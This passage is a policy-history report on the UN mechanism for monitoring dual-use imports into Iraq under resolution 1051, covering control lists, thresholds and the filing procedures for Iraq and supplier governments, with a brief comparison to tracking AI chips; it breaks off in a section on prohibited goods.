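# Monitoring Dual-Use Imports into Iraq under Security Council Resolution 1051, and Whether the Method Could Track AI Chips

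## Why the Security Council set out to monitor Iraq's imports

The export/import monitoring mechanism for Iraq was an international reporting system for goods that could help the country rebuild weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council approved it in resolution 1051 on 27 March 1996. Iraq had to notify the United Nations of certain foreign purchases before shipment, and so did every government whose companies were making the sale. The mechanism mainly covered dual-use items, which are goods or technologies that can serve either permitted civilian work or a prohibited weapons programme.

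The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the mechanism together. The Council had created UNSCOM in 1991 to disarm Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear matters. A notification gave the two organisations information about a sale and was not an application for permission.

### How Iraq bought its weapons programmes

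Iraq began to modernise its industry and its armed forces in the early 1970s, and both efforts relied heavily on foreign technology, equipment and materials. Its oil made it an attractive customer. The main source for this history is *Iraq’s procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. UNMOVIC found that between the mid-1970s and 1990 more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment or materials that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of transshipment companies helped deliver the goods. The suppliers ranged from government agencies to individual brokers, and only some knew what Iraq wanted the goods for.

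These figures exclude the nuclear programme, which was outside UNMOVIC's mandate, so the count for all of Iraq's weapons programmes is at least as high. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because UNMOVIC withheld the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals from a fuller version of the history, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, and gave Iraq's own 2002 declaration as the chapter's source.

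The chemical weapons programme was the most dependent on imports. Iraq imported about 95 per cent of the precursor chemicals from which it made chemical warfare agents, and the vast majority of its processing equipment. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not specifically as weapons plants. In the early 1980s a foreign company tested artillery projectiles and rocket warheads for Iraq, filling some of them with materials that simulated chemical weapons, and then sold it assemblies for 50,000 projectiles and 25,000 rockets. The missile programme also needed imported components, machinery and raw materials.

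Iraq equipped its biological programme differently, taking most of the production equipment from domestic facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes. It also made biological warfare agents at a plant that a foreign contractor had built to produce foot-and-mouth vaccine. A licensing officer in the exporting country could have examined such a sale carefully and found nothing wrong, because the diversion happened later, inside Iraq.

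### How brokers and false certificates defeated export licensing

Until the mid-1980s Iraq had little need to hide its purchases, because no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological items or missile technology. Its agencies opened accounts at the Central Bank of Iraq or the Rafidain Bank and signed contracts directly with suppliers, who usually arranged the shipping.

That changed in 1984, after a UN investigation confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments began to require licences for exports of certain chemicals. In 1985 some of them started to harmonise their rules through an informal body, the Australia Group, which later extended its controls to equipment. Seven states formed a similar arrangement for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in 1987. Iraq has acknowledged that these measures hampered its weapons programmes.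 Its chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, its biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated plant, and its two-stage missile project suffered.

Iraq responded by putting more companies between itself and the manufacturer. As UNMOVIC described it, a purchase began with an Iraqi organisation that had a plausible civilian reason to buy. The State Organization for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry handled contracts for the chemical programme as if the oil industry needed the goods, and the biological programme obtained some laboratory equipment through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health. This front organisation dealt with a broker with an office in a third country. The end-user certificate, which names the final user of the goods for the licensing authority, also came from that country. The broker then engaged a trading company to buy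 the goods, so the manufacturer never had to deal with an Iraqi firm. Freight handlers moved the goods through several ports to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi shipping company carried them over the border.

Iraq obtained over 1,000 tons of precursors through such chains. One foreign supplier sold it several hundred tons of a key precursor under a false end-user certificate. The chains were expensive because every link needed its own bank accounts and added to the price. Iraq also moved its purchases to countries that had not yet introduced controls, bought some goods in excess and stored them, and avoided a paper trail by paying cash where brokers would take it. According to UNMOVIC's longer account, it also tried to buy foreign companies to get their technology.

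UNMOVIC concluded that licensing had significantly slowed Iraq's procurement but not stopped it, and that certificates could not solve the problem without on-site checks of the goods. As an inspection body, UNMOVIC had a stake in that conclusion, but the facts support it. A licensing authority sees a sale from the exporter's side and relies on what the buyer declares, and Iraq had learned to supply the right documents.

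### From sanctions to a plan for monitoring

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)* cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade. It passed by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required all states to prevent the sale of any goods to Iraq except medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. It also created a committee of all Council members to monitor the sanctions. This committee, known as the 661 Committee or Sanctions Committee, later decided which other civilian goods Iraq could buy.

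After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of its chemical and biological weapons, all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that produced them. The Council called for a special commission, the future UNSCOM, to inspect and supervise this work. It assigned nuclear disarmament to the IAEA, which was to take custody of Iraq's weapon-usable nuclear material and inspect its nuclear sites with UNSCOM's help. UNSCOM could also name further sites for inspection, including nuclear ones.

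According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April and declared on 18 April that it had no biological weapons programme. It maintained that denial for four years, and import records helped to end it. Inspectors found the original packaging of some materials in Iraq and traced the supplier, who told them the types and quantities of bacterial growth media Iraq had bought. They presented these findings to Iraq, which admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme. Import data could therefore reveal a hidden programme as well as help inspectors track individual goods.

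Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept the destruction of its existing weapons and to undertake never to acquire such weapons again, and the Council asked for plans to monitor that undertaking over the long term. The resolution also promised to end the ban on Iraq's exports, above all its oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and to review the limits on civilian imports every sixty days. The ban on arms and weapons-related items would continue. But once the wider embargo ended, Iraq would have money again, and foreign companies could sell it ordinary pumps, reactor vessels and machine tools, the sort of goods it had used to make weapons before.

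The UN Security Council (1991) took up this difficulty in resolution 715, adopted unanimously on 11 October 1991. The Council approved two monitoring plans, one from UNSCOM and one from the IAEA. In paragraph 7, it asked the two organisations and the 661 Committee to develop a mechanism together for monitoring "any future sales or supplies" of relevant items to Iraq from abroad. UNSCOM's plan already listed items to watch, and the United Nations (1995) later recalled that these lists were meant to feed into the mechanism.

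### Why a system for the time after sanctions began early

The word "future" in paragraph 7 referred to the period after sanctions. In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) still expected notifications to begin when the Council lifted the sanctions on dual-purpose items. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995*, which proposed the mechanism to the Council, reflected the same reading. According to the letter, the system had to be in place before the Council eased the embargo, and until then the 661 Committee would go on deciding each request to sell listed items to Iraq.

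By the spring of 1996 UNSCOM wanted to start monitoring imports at once, because dual-use goods were already arriving. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (April 1996) warned that without timely information about these goods, inspectors were less able to ensure that Iraq did not misuse them. Vaccines, for example, count as dual-use items, but Iraq could import them lawfully because the embargo exempted medical supplies. The exemption also meant that vaccine shipments did not need a decision by the 661 Committee, which would have alerted the inspectors.

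Iraq's imports were likely to grow. On 14 April 1995 the Council had voted 15 to 0 for resolution 986, which temporarily authorised Iraq to export oil to pay for humanitarian supplies (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq-Kuwait*, 2003). This was the basis of the oil-for-food programme. UNMOVIC later gave the expected growth in trade as the reason for pressing ahead with the import mechanism. UNSCOM also had a financial interest in oil-for-food, since resolution 986 set aside part of the oil money for its operating costs. In October 1996, with the resolution still not in effect, UNSCOM warned that its cash would run out by the end of the year.

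UNSCOM also pointed to illicit buying, citing Iraq's elaborate buying network as a reason to introduce the mechanism early. Between 1993 and 1995, a foreign individual under contract to several Iraqi missile establishments visited three countries in search of missile guidance parts, opened an office and bank accounts in one of them, and shipped parts through a chain of private companies. Authorities in a third country intercepted one shipment on its way to Iraq. This case is a weaker argument for the mechanism than the vaccines, because the parts were for missiles that Iraq could not lawfully have, and nobody in the chain would have filed a notification. Catching such a purchase depended on foreign customs officers, intelligence, or a search inside Iraq.

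### The vote of 27 March 1996

The December proposal came from Tono Eitel, the German ambassador who chaired the 661 Committee. By his account, the work had taken more than four years. The proposal's central idea was that Iraq and the supplier's government would independently report each sale, including the goods and their end user, and that inspectors could then visit the goods. The drafters accepted that nobody would inspect every import. They thought the system could still be credible because UNSCOM and the IAEA had the right to search anywhere in Iraq, and no other export or import control at the time was backed by such inspection rights. They also wanted to keep the burden on governments light enough that companies would report.

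France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996), and all 15 members voted for it. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state, so all supplier governments had a duty to report. The resolution left the sanctions unchanged. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to Iraq still needed the 661 Committee's approval, and the notification was an additional requirement.

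The UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996) shows that members agreed on the text but expected different things from it. Italy's representative, the most hopeful, expected that Iraq would no longer be able to produce weapons of mass destruction and that the mechanism would eventually benefit Iraq by encouraging other countries to trade with it. Eitel called the mechanism a prerequisite for lifting sanctions. The American representative agreed, but said that only a new attitude of cooperation in Baghdad would bring the end of sanctions closer, and he still very much doubted Iraq's commitment not to rearm. Indonesia asked for a prompt review of the sanctions if Iraq proved to be complying, so that the suffering of its people could end.

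They also disagreed about when the mechanism would be useful. The United States and the United Kingdom expected it to help immediately with the small volume of dual-use goods already entering Iraq. The British representative noted that it would matter more if the talks on resolution 986 succeeded. Russia thought the mechanism could work in practice only once sanctions had ended and Iraq began to import dual-use goods. But within months, with sanctions still fully in force, Iraq had filed a number of notifications, mainly for chemical-related materials.

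Egypt was also uneasy that the mechanism had no time limit, which it called unprecedented for the Council. Russia wanted guarantees for trade secrets. It also feared double standards if UNSCOM advised one country against a sale because Iraq already had enough of a product, and it suggested that UNSCOM should then tell that country what others had sold. Otherwise, a state that reported honestly might lose business to a competitor. Russia's suggestion was awkward to carry out because the Council had allowed only UNSCOM and the IAEA to have the information in notifications.

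### Two starting dates

Iraq had to begin within 60 days of the vote, by 26 May 1996. According to UNSCOM's next report under the same title (October 1996), UNSCOM and the IAEA prepared by giving Iraq the necessary documents, sending experts to Baghdad to explain the requirements, and stationing the first export/import monitoring group there to receive Iraq's forms.

For all other states, the duty to notify would begin when the UN Secretary-General and the Director General of the IAEA reported that they were satisfied the states were ready. On 7 May UNSCOM sent every government a two-volume handbook. On 18 July its chairman wrote to the members of the Council and to Iraq's former major suppliers, proposing to start on 1 October unless he received sufficient written indications by 15 September that this was not possible. Only one government, which UNSCOM did not name, replied that it was not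 ready. The Secretary-General and the Director General informed the Council of the effective date in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1996*, and supplier governments' duty to notify began on 1 October.

The fact that only one government refused is weak evidence that the others were ready. Silence in response to the letter counted as consent. The letter went to Council members and Iraq's old suppliers, but Iraq had shown in the 1980s that it would switch to buying from countries with weaker controls. Because of the staggered start, only Iraq had to report for four months, and inspectors could not count on a supplier's notification to compare with Iraq's.

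The mechanism remains a rare case in which both the buyer and the sellers' governments had to report ordinary commercial goods to an international body that could send inspectors to check them. Russia's representative told the Council that the mechanism created no precedents. AI chips are processors built to train or run large AI models, and are usually sold in servers for data centers. Like the goods monitored in Iraq, they are commercial products whose significance depends on who uses them. How well did the mechanism detect what Iraq was buying, and could governments track AI chips the same way?

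## Deciding which goods must be reported

Annexes to the UNSCOM and IAEA monitoring plans listed the goods whose sale had to be reported. UNSCOM wrote the chemical, biological and missile lists, and the IAEA wrote the nuclear one.

The original 1991 annexes described many goods only in general terms. While preparing the import mechanism, UNSCOM found that customs officers would need to know exactly which items to look for, so it rewrote its three lists with the help of international experts. The new lists appeared in March 1995 in the UN Security Council's *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995). UNSCOM told the Council that they spelled out the old lists without materially changing them. The IAEA revised its nuclear list the same month.

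The 1996 *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq* made these lists usable for export offices. It sorted the goods into 40 categories and gave each item a code. In C10040110-23, for example, C stands for the chemical annex, 10040110 refers to paragraph 10.4.1.1, and 23 is the category for corrosion-resistant production equipment. Because invoices often use trade names, the handbook also listed synonyms. It gave more than twenty for isopropanol, a common solvent, including the name of a hand disinfectant. Exporters who did not know the technical term could consult an index, *Alphabetic Item Descriptions and Their Corresponding Commodity Designator Codes*, which includes ordinary goods such as crop sprayers and digital computers.

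### Prohibited, single-purpose and dual-use goods

The mechanism Eitel (1995) sent the Council in *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* covered three classes of goods: prohibited items, permitted items made for a single purpose, and dual-use items.

Iraq could acquire prohibited items only under narrow exceptions. In the chemical annex these items form List B, whose 19 entries include mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. List B also contains chemicals that Iraq had used as essential precursors. One entry is thiodiglycol, which Iraq could use to make mustard gas but which also has civilian uses in inks and dyes. Thiodiglycol would count as dual-use in a general export-control list, but UNSCOM was writing for a single country and took Iraq's history into account.

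Iraq needed UNSCOM's consent in advance to import a prohibited chemical or biological item under an exception. It then had to send the consent to the supplier, whose government attached it to the notification. If a company told its government that Iraq had tried to buy such an item without consent, the government had to inform the Joint Unit, the joint UNSCOM-IAEA office in New York that received all notifications. The IAEA's plan required prior approval for nuclear transfers while sanctions lasted.

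The mechanism called the permitted single-purpose goods "non-proscribed dedicated-use items" and gave no examples. Rocket engines and guidance sets seem to fit, because they have little use outside rockets and similar vehicles, and Iraq could still keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. But the arms embargo continued to bar foreign companies from selling Iraq such parts for military use, so UNSCOM had little reason to expect notifications of this kind.

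Most of the mechanism's work concerned dual-use items. The chemical annex put these in List A, which has 63 entries. Many are basic industrial chemicals, such as chlorine, sulphur and phosphorus. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as poison gases in the First World War, are also on List A because industry needs them in large amounts. The division between List A and List B therefore depended on whether Iraq had a credible civilian use for a chemical, rather than how poisonous it was. Iraq did not need UNSCOM's consent to buy List A chemicals.

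### Why Iraq had the longer list

Iraq had to report a wider range of goods than its suppliers' governments did. Paragraph 12 of the mechanism required Iraq to report everything covered by the plans and annexes, whether the text named an item specifically or only described it in general terms. Paragraph 13 required supplier governments to report only items that the annexes "specifically identified", and a note listed the paragraphs containing those items.

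The difference is clearest in the biological annex, which has a long main list and a more exact appendix. Suppliers had to follow only the appendix.

| Goods | Main list | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | Any pharmaceutical milling equipment | Mills that can produce particles of 10 microns or less |
| Chromatography equipment, which separates mixtures | Any equipment for preparative separations | Columns with a volume above 2 litres |
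| Shakers for growing cultures | Any shaker designed or accepted for this use | Shakers with a total flask capacity above 5 litres |
| Microorganisms | World Health Organization risk groups II, III and IV | Risk groups III and IV |

If a foreign company sold an Iraqi drug factory a mill that could grind powder no finer than 50 microns, Iraq had to declare the mill, but the company's government did not have to report the sale. The same was true of a culture of measles virus, which UNSCOM placed in risk group II.

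The texts are not fully consistent on this point. The biological annex limited Iraq's import reports to the items in the appendix. UNSCOM therefore learned of the additional goods on the main list mainly from Iraq's regular declarations about its sites, which could come months after a shipment arrived.

Paragraph 10 of the chemical annex covers equipment "capable of being used" in work with the listed chemicals, then names particular kinds, with their sizes and materials. Read together with the mechanism, it required Iraq to declare any capable equipment, while a supplier only needed to check the named kinds.

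An exporter's sales office could tell whether a product was reportable by comparing its data sheet with a numerical threshold, without knowing how a weapons designer might use it. A government could put the same thresholds into its export regulations. If a government disagreed with UNSCOM or the IAEA about whether a sale was reportable, the two sides would first consult confidentially, and either could then take the matter to the Council or the 661 Committee.

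The drawback was that inspectors had no supplier's report to compare with Iraq's for goods described only in general terms. If Iraq left such an item out, they could learn of it only by finding it themselves or from intelligence and other outside sources. Iraq's early record gave little reason to trust it to report these goods fully. When Iraq accepted the monitoring plans, UNSCOM told it that its earlier reports on its dual-purpose capabilities were inadequate and demanded full declarations (UN Security Council, 1994). UNSCOM received these in mid-January 1994 and supplemented them with its own inspection results.

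Some of the gaps may have been honest mistakes, because general descriptions are also hard for the buyer to apply. In November 1993, IAEA inspectors had to clarify with Iraqi officials what the nuclear annex required Iraq to report. For this work they visited 17 establishments and compared Iraq's equipment declarations with information from outside the country. Iraq then submitted a revised declaration. A vague list can also give a dishonest buyer an excuse for leaving something out.

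### Just above and just below a threshold

Whether an item had to be reported depended heavily on its parameters. For example, a supplier's government had to report a reactor vessel, in which chemical plants mix and heat ingredients, if it held 50 litres or more and was "corrosion resistant". Under the annex's definition of that term, every surface in direct contact with the chemicals had to be made of glass, ceramic, titanium, an alloy with more than 40 per cent nickel, or one of several other listed materials.

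Suppose an Iraqi pesticide factory ordered a 50-litre glass-lined vessel. The supplier's government would have had to report it. The government would not have had to report a 49-litre vessel of the same design, which was just below the threshold, or a 5,000-litre vessel of ordinary stainless steel, because common stainless steels contain too little nickel to meet the definition. Iraq would still have had to declare these two vessels if the factory could use them for work with listed chemicals.

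The 50-litre threshold was low compared with European Union export controls on similar vessels, which start above 100 litres. A buyer could still have ordered ten 45-litre vessels, with a total capacity of 450 litres, without triggering any report from abroad on the vessels. UNSCOM made such evasion harder by listing the connecting equipment separately. Corrosion-resistant pumps were reportable from a flow of 10 litres a minute, and corrosion-resistant pipes and valves from an inner diameter of 12.5 millimetres. To avoid reporting entirely, the buyer would have had to keep every part of the plant small or use other materials.

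For some missile equipment, UNSCOM set two thresholds. Goods above the lower one were reportable, and goods above the higher one were prohibited.

| Equipment | Reportable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps for liquid propellants (any one value is enough) | 6,000 revolutions a minute, 4,000 kilopascals of pressure, or 200 litres a minute | 8,000 revolutions a minute, 7,000 kilopascals, or 450 litres a minute |
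| Servo valves that respond in under 100 milliseconds | 5 litres a minute at 4,000 kilopascals | 24 litres a minute at 7,000 kilopascals |
| Batch mixers with vacuum, temperature control and an off-centre mixing shaft | 110 litres or more | More than 210 litres |

A propellant pump had to be reported if it ran at 6,000 revolutions a minute or more, and Iraq could not have one that ran at 8,000 or more. A slower pump still had to be reported if it moved at least 200 litres a minute or if its pressure was high enough. The range between the two speed limits seems to have let Iraq obtain equipment suited to the shorter-range missiles it could keep.

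Thresholds on volume are easier to get around than thresholds on precision, because several small vessels can replace a large one. The missile annex covered gyroscopes with a drift of less than 5 degrees an hour, and a buyer who needs that precision gains little from ordering more of a worse model. Computing power is more like volume, since data centers connect AI chips in large numbers.

### The compendium of definitions

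Governments could not decide every case from numbers alone, because many entries depended on phrases such as "usable in missile systems". Under the mechanism, they were therefore to receive a compendium of definitions with the same legal status as the annexes. The compendium formed part of the *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, and its drafters took the definitions from the revised annexes and from terms already used in international trade.

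Two of these definitions affected many missile entries. "Designed or modified" applied to an item whose development or modification had given it the properties needed for a particular purpose. "Usable in" was much broader and covered any item suitable for the purpose, even if nobody had configured or modified it for that.

Gyroscopes came under the broader phrase, so an exporter's government had to report the sale of an aircraft gyroscope if it was accurate enough and would also work in a missile. Radar altimeters came under the narrower phrase. They had to be reported only if someone had designed or modified them for use in missile systems, which excluded altimeters built purely for civilian aircraft. Goods that fit the narrower phrase had to be reported even if they had civilian customers, because the definition expressly allowed for other applications.

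The phrase "usable in" removed some of the certainty that paragraph 13 had given exporters. Even given an exact drift rate, a company had to judge whether its gyroscope would work in a missile, and two companies could reach different answers about similar products.

The compendium also controlled knowledge less strictly than equipment. It defined technology to include blueprints, manuals, training and consulting, but it left countries to control training and other technical assistance as far as their own laws permitted. A foreign engineer who advised an Iraqi plant might therefore attract less scrutiny than the equipment he recommended.

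### The choice between a broad list and a narrow one

The drafters wanted to hear about every sale that mattered while "keeping data volume manageable for all concerned", so every entry on the list involved a trade-off. A broad list makes it harder for a buyer to avoid reporting, but someone has to read the forms it produces about harmless trade. A narrow list reduces that work, but a buyer can use it to work out which unlisted goods would serve the same purpose.

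UNSCOM chose to cover chemicals broadly. List A set no minimum quantity and included mixtures, so even a single drum of chlorine for treating drinking water had to be reported. Most of the forms were bound to concern ordinary business. But leaving out common chemicals would have been risky, because Iraq had imported nearly all of its precursors and small orders can add up to a large stock. With every shipment on file, inspectors could compare the total with what Iraqi industry plausibly needed.

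The biological list was broad in places too. It set no minimum size for fermenters, so it covered small laboratory models as well as production tanks. Suppliers also had to report sales of *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. UNSCOM acknowledged that its grouping of microorganisms did not fully match the World Health Organization's criteria, but asked governments to follow UNSCOM's grouping for Iraq anyway.

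For production equipment, UNSCOM relied more on thresholds and accepted the risk that Iraq would buy just below them. The risk was real, because Iraq had changed how and where it bought goods after governments began to introduce export controls in 1984. Iraq had a broader reporting duty than its suppliers, which gave companies exact lists while keeping coverage wide inside Iraq. This arrangement worked only to the extent that Iraq declared honestly or inspectors found what it had left out.

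A fixed threshold can also come to cover more goods as technology improves. The nuclear list covered digital computers with a theoretical performance of 12.5 million operations a second or more, except for certain medical systems. New office computers in 1996 commonly ran at 100 million cycles a second or faster and exceeded that limit. An entry that might once have covered mainly scientific machines therefore applied to ordinary office equipment, and each new generation of computers would make it less useful for finding a weapons programme.

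### How the lists could change

The drafters expected the lists to need updating. UNSCOM's 1991 plan allowed it to revise the annexes in light of experience without a Security Council vote, as long as it informed the Council beforehand and told Iraq about the changes. In March 1995, UNSCOM sent the Council its rewritten lists and said it would notify Iraq 30 days later unless the Council instructed otherwise. The IAEA had amended its nuclear list earlier, as the UN Security Council's *Note transmitting communication from the Director General of IAEA amending Annex 3* records.

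The chemical annex also provided that UNSCOM would add chemicals if new production processes or new warfare agents appeared. Changes required more diplomacy once other governments had to use the lists. The 1995 mechanism called for consulting interested states before an amendment, as well as notifying the Council. Even renumbering paragraphs meant sending a circular to every government, because the numbers identified which entries suppliers had to follow.

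The next full revision came only in 2001. The Council had asked for updated lists in December 1999, in resolution 1284, which also created UNMOVIC, but UNMOVIC and the IAEA did not submit their revisions until 1 June 2001. According to UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), it wrote to all states on 29 June and its new lists took effect on 13 July, which gave export authorities two weeks to adjust. The revised nuclear list took effect on 1 September, according to a letter from the IAEA's director general that Annan forwarded to the Council in *Letter dated 23 August 2001 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2001). For the seven weeks in between, exporters had to use the new chemical, biological and missile lists alongside the old nuclear one.

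These revisions applied only to the lists for import and export notifications. The broader lists for Iraq's regular declarations, part of UNSCOM's original monitoring plan, had not changed since 1995, as UNMOVIC later noted. By 2001 the difference had little immediate effect, because Iraq had stopped sending declarations and notifications at the end of 1998, and only supplier governments were still filing reports. In 2002 the dual-use entries also became part of the UN Security Council's *Goods Review List*, which identified goods that needed review before sale to Iraq.

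## Reporting a sale: what Iraq and the supplier's government each filed

Suppose that in January 1997 an Iraqi fertiliser plant ordered a 2,000-litre glass-lined reactor from a European manufacturer. The vessel was above the 50-litre threshold and its lining met the chemical annex's definition of "corrosion resistant", so Iraq and the manufacturer's government both had to report the sale. Because sanctions were still in force, the sale also needed the 661 Committee's approval. The table follows the order through both procedures.

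| Stage | Who acted | What they sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order placed | Iraq | Notification of the planned import | Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, which forwarded it to the Joint Unit in New York |
| Iraq's form received | Joint Unit | Transaction number | Iraq, which passed it to the manufacturer |
| Before export, while sanctions lasted | Manufacturer's government | Request for approval, with the contract | 661 Committee |
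| Before shipment | Manufacturer's government | Notification of the planned export | Joint Unit |
| Any important change of plan | Iraq and the manufacturer's government | Correction | Joint Unit |
| After arrival | Iraq | Entry in its next half-yearly declaration | UNSCOM |

### Iraq's first form and the transaction number

Under the provisions the UN Security Council approved, Iraq had to report the order before shipment, preferably as early in the transaction as possible. It delivered the form to the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, the inspectors' base in Iraq, where a small office of export/import specialists sent it to New York. The Joint Unit then gave the transaction a unique number.

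Iraq had to pass this number to the manufacturer and make sure the company understood its part in the reporting. Both sides then used the number in all later correspondence, so they did not have to describe the goods again in each letter. If the fertiliser plant called its purchase a "reactor" and the manufacturer's invoice listed an "agitated vessel", officials could tell from the number that the two forms concerned the same object.

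The manufacturer's government could file its form without a number if it did not have one. A form without a number might mean only that the company had reported the sale before Iraq did. It could also be the first sign that Iraq did not intend to report the purchase, and UNSCOM had to find out which was true.

Because Iraq told the supplier about the number and explained the procedure, the two reports were less independent than they looked. A buyer and seller who had agreed to describe a vessel falsely could have filed matching forms, and only someone who looked at the vessel would have noticed.

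The Council's provisions left detailed deadlines to circular notes from UNSCOM and the IAEA, but the biological annex already required Iraq to give at least 60 days' notice. *Article III* (Pearson, 1998), a briefing paper on controlling exports of biological materials, reprints the annex. At the UN Security Council meeting that approved the mechanism, Russia's representative asked for more clarity about due dates and the content of the forms, and for a briefing in New York for national experts. This request was reasonable, because a government that filed its form the day before a ship sailed would still have reported "in advance of shipment" but would have left inspectors little time to prepare.

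### What the two forms contained

UNSCOM and the IAEA designed one set of forms for Iraq and another for supplier governments. The loose-leaf first volume of the United Nations' *Handbook for notifications of exports to Iraq* (1996) contains both sets. Each form had two parts and a section for acknowledging receipt, and officials had to complete it in English or French.

The manufacturer reported the sale through its government, which had to give the UN in New York four things: the supplier's name, a description of the goods, the end user or consignee, and the expected date of dispatch. The description also had to cover any technology in the sale, such as design drawings. The government had to add any other useful information it had.

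Letting governments name either the "end user" or the "consignee" was a weakness. A consignee is whoever the shipment is addressed to, and in Iraq this was often a state trading company or a ministry's purchasing office. A government that named only the consignee would have met its obligation, but inspectors would have had to depend on Iraq to learn which site was getting the reactor.

Iraq had to provide more. The biological annex gives the clearest list of what it had to report about each import:

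- the type and quantity of the goods
- the exporting country and the specific exporter
- the place and time of entry into Iraq
- the site that would use the goods, and for what purpose
- the Iraqi organisation importing them

These requirements applied to biological items, but inspectors would have needed the same facts to find a chemical reactor and judge whether it belonged where it was. The stated purpose was especially useful because inspectors could compare it with what the plant made.

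Both sides had to report substantive changes as soon as they learned of them. If the manufacturer finished the reactor two months late, its government had to correct the shipping date. A change of destination mattered more. If Iraq decided to send the reactor to a pesticide factory instead, it had to tell the Joint Unit, but the manufacturer's government could report the change only if someone told it.

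According to Pearson, the first six months of reporting by both sides, which ended in April 1997, produced about 80 forms for some 30 transactions. That average of more than two forms per transaction fits a system in which Iraq and the supplier's government each filed at least one. Some transactions also included several items with different delivery dates. Officials could read every form at this volume, so the figures are weak evidence of how the system would have handled normal trade.

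### The papers Iraq had to keep

Iraq had to keep a file on every import it reported, with documents such as the contract, the shipping papers and the letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the seller. It kept complete files at the point of entry and at the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors. Copies had to accompany the reactor from the border to the fertiliser plant, which also had to keep the relevant technical documents, such as the reactor's drawings and operating manual, for inspectors to see.

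Under these rules, inspectors could trace the reactor from the border to its destination or from the plant back to its seller. Iraq could have forged the papers only by changing them consistently in several places, and it could not alter the records of the manufacturer, the foreign bank or the shipping company. UNMOVIC later found that, despite Iraq's efforts at concealment, purchases left traces in Iraqi ministries and banks as well as in the supplier and transit countries.

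In May 1996, UNSCOM sent a team to Iraqi facilities that handled imports, following a similar inspection in 1995. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), which contains UNSCOM's October report, the teams wanted to learn how Iraq's existing import system worked in practice so that UNSCOM could adapt the notifications to it.

Once the reactor was in place, Iraq had to include it in its next half-yearly declaration. Iraq also had to report any later export of the reactor, even in modified form. Without this rule, it could have explained a missing reactor by claiming to have sold it abroad.

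### Why a notification was not a licence

Neither Iraq nor the manufacturer needed the Joint Unit's permission for the sale. The unit could only receive information about dual-use goods and pass it to the inspectors, whereas an export licensing office can stop goods from leaving the country. Council members cared about this difference. Egypt, Germany and Indonesia stressed Iraq's right to import goods for civilian purposes, and Russia's representative was pleased that the negotiations had strengthened the mechanism's character as purely a notification system.

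UNSCOM and the IAEA could still respond if the orders looked suspicious. If the fertiliser plant had ordered ten reactors when it could use only two, UNSCOM would first have told Iraq what it had found and called on it to stop arranging such purchases. The Joint Unit would then have sent a circular to all states, recommending that they make no new commitments to supply Iraq with reactors until further notice. UNSCOM could have confidentially discussed any contracts already in progress with the governments concerned, but it could not have cancelled them itself.

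Iraq faced a serious penalty for failing to report an import. If inspectors found an item that Iraq should have notified, they were to presume strongly that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose. The item could then be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless under the same rules as Iraq's old weapons equipment. Even a plant manager with a legitimate use for a reactor therefore had good reason to make sure it was reported. The mechanism set no comparable penalty for foreign companies and left each government to decide how to enforce their duty to report.

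This division was sensible for dual-use goods because UNSCOM did not have to decide in advance whether each pump or vessel was harmless, which is hard to judge from paperwork, and Iraq's factories did not have to wait for a decision. But the approach depended on inspectors being able to visit the goods afterwards. Without those visits, the Joint Unit would have had a record of Iraq's purchases but no way to learn how Iraq used them.

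### The 661 Committee's separate decision

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* kept the 661 Committee's approval as a separate step until the Council decided otherwise. The Committee had to ask UNSCOM or the IAEA for advice on each request. If it approved the sale, it informed them so that they could arrange to monitor the goods.

Under the oil-for-food programme, the exporter's government sent the Committee the contract and other documents. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme published a version of the rules, from 2002 or later, that also limited payments from Iraq's UN-controlled oil account to goods on a list Iraq had submitted to the Secretary-General. A manufacturer that bypassed the Committee would have had to find another way to be paid. From 2002, inspectors reviewed contracts for listed goods before the Committee saw them.

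UNSCOM could therefore learn about the reactor from Iraq's form, the supplier's government's form and the request for approval. The mechanism was designed for the period after sanctions, when there would be no more requests for approval, but UNSCOM never operated it in that period. When the notifications of 1996 to 1998 worked well, the Committee's approval requirement may have been at least part of the reason, because companies that needed permission already had to tell their governments about their sales.

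### Prohibited goods, emergency vaccines and refused exports

Under the monitoring plans themselves, only prohibited items and nuclear transfers needed prior approval. Once sanctions ended, nuclear transfers were to go through the ordinary notification procedure instead.

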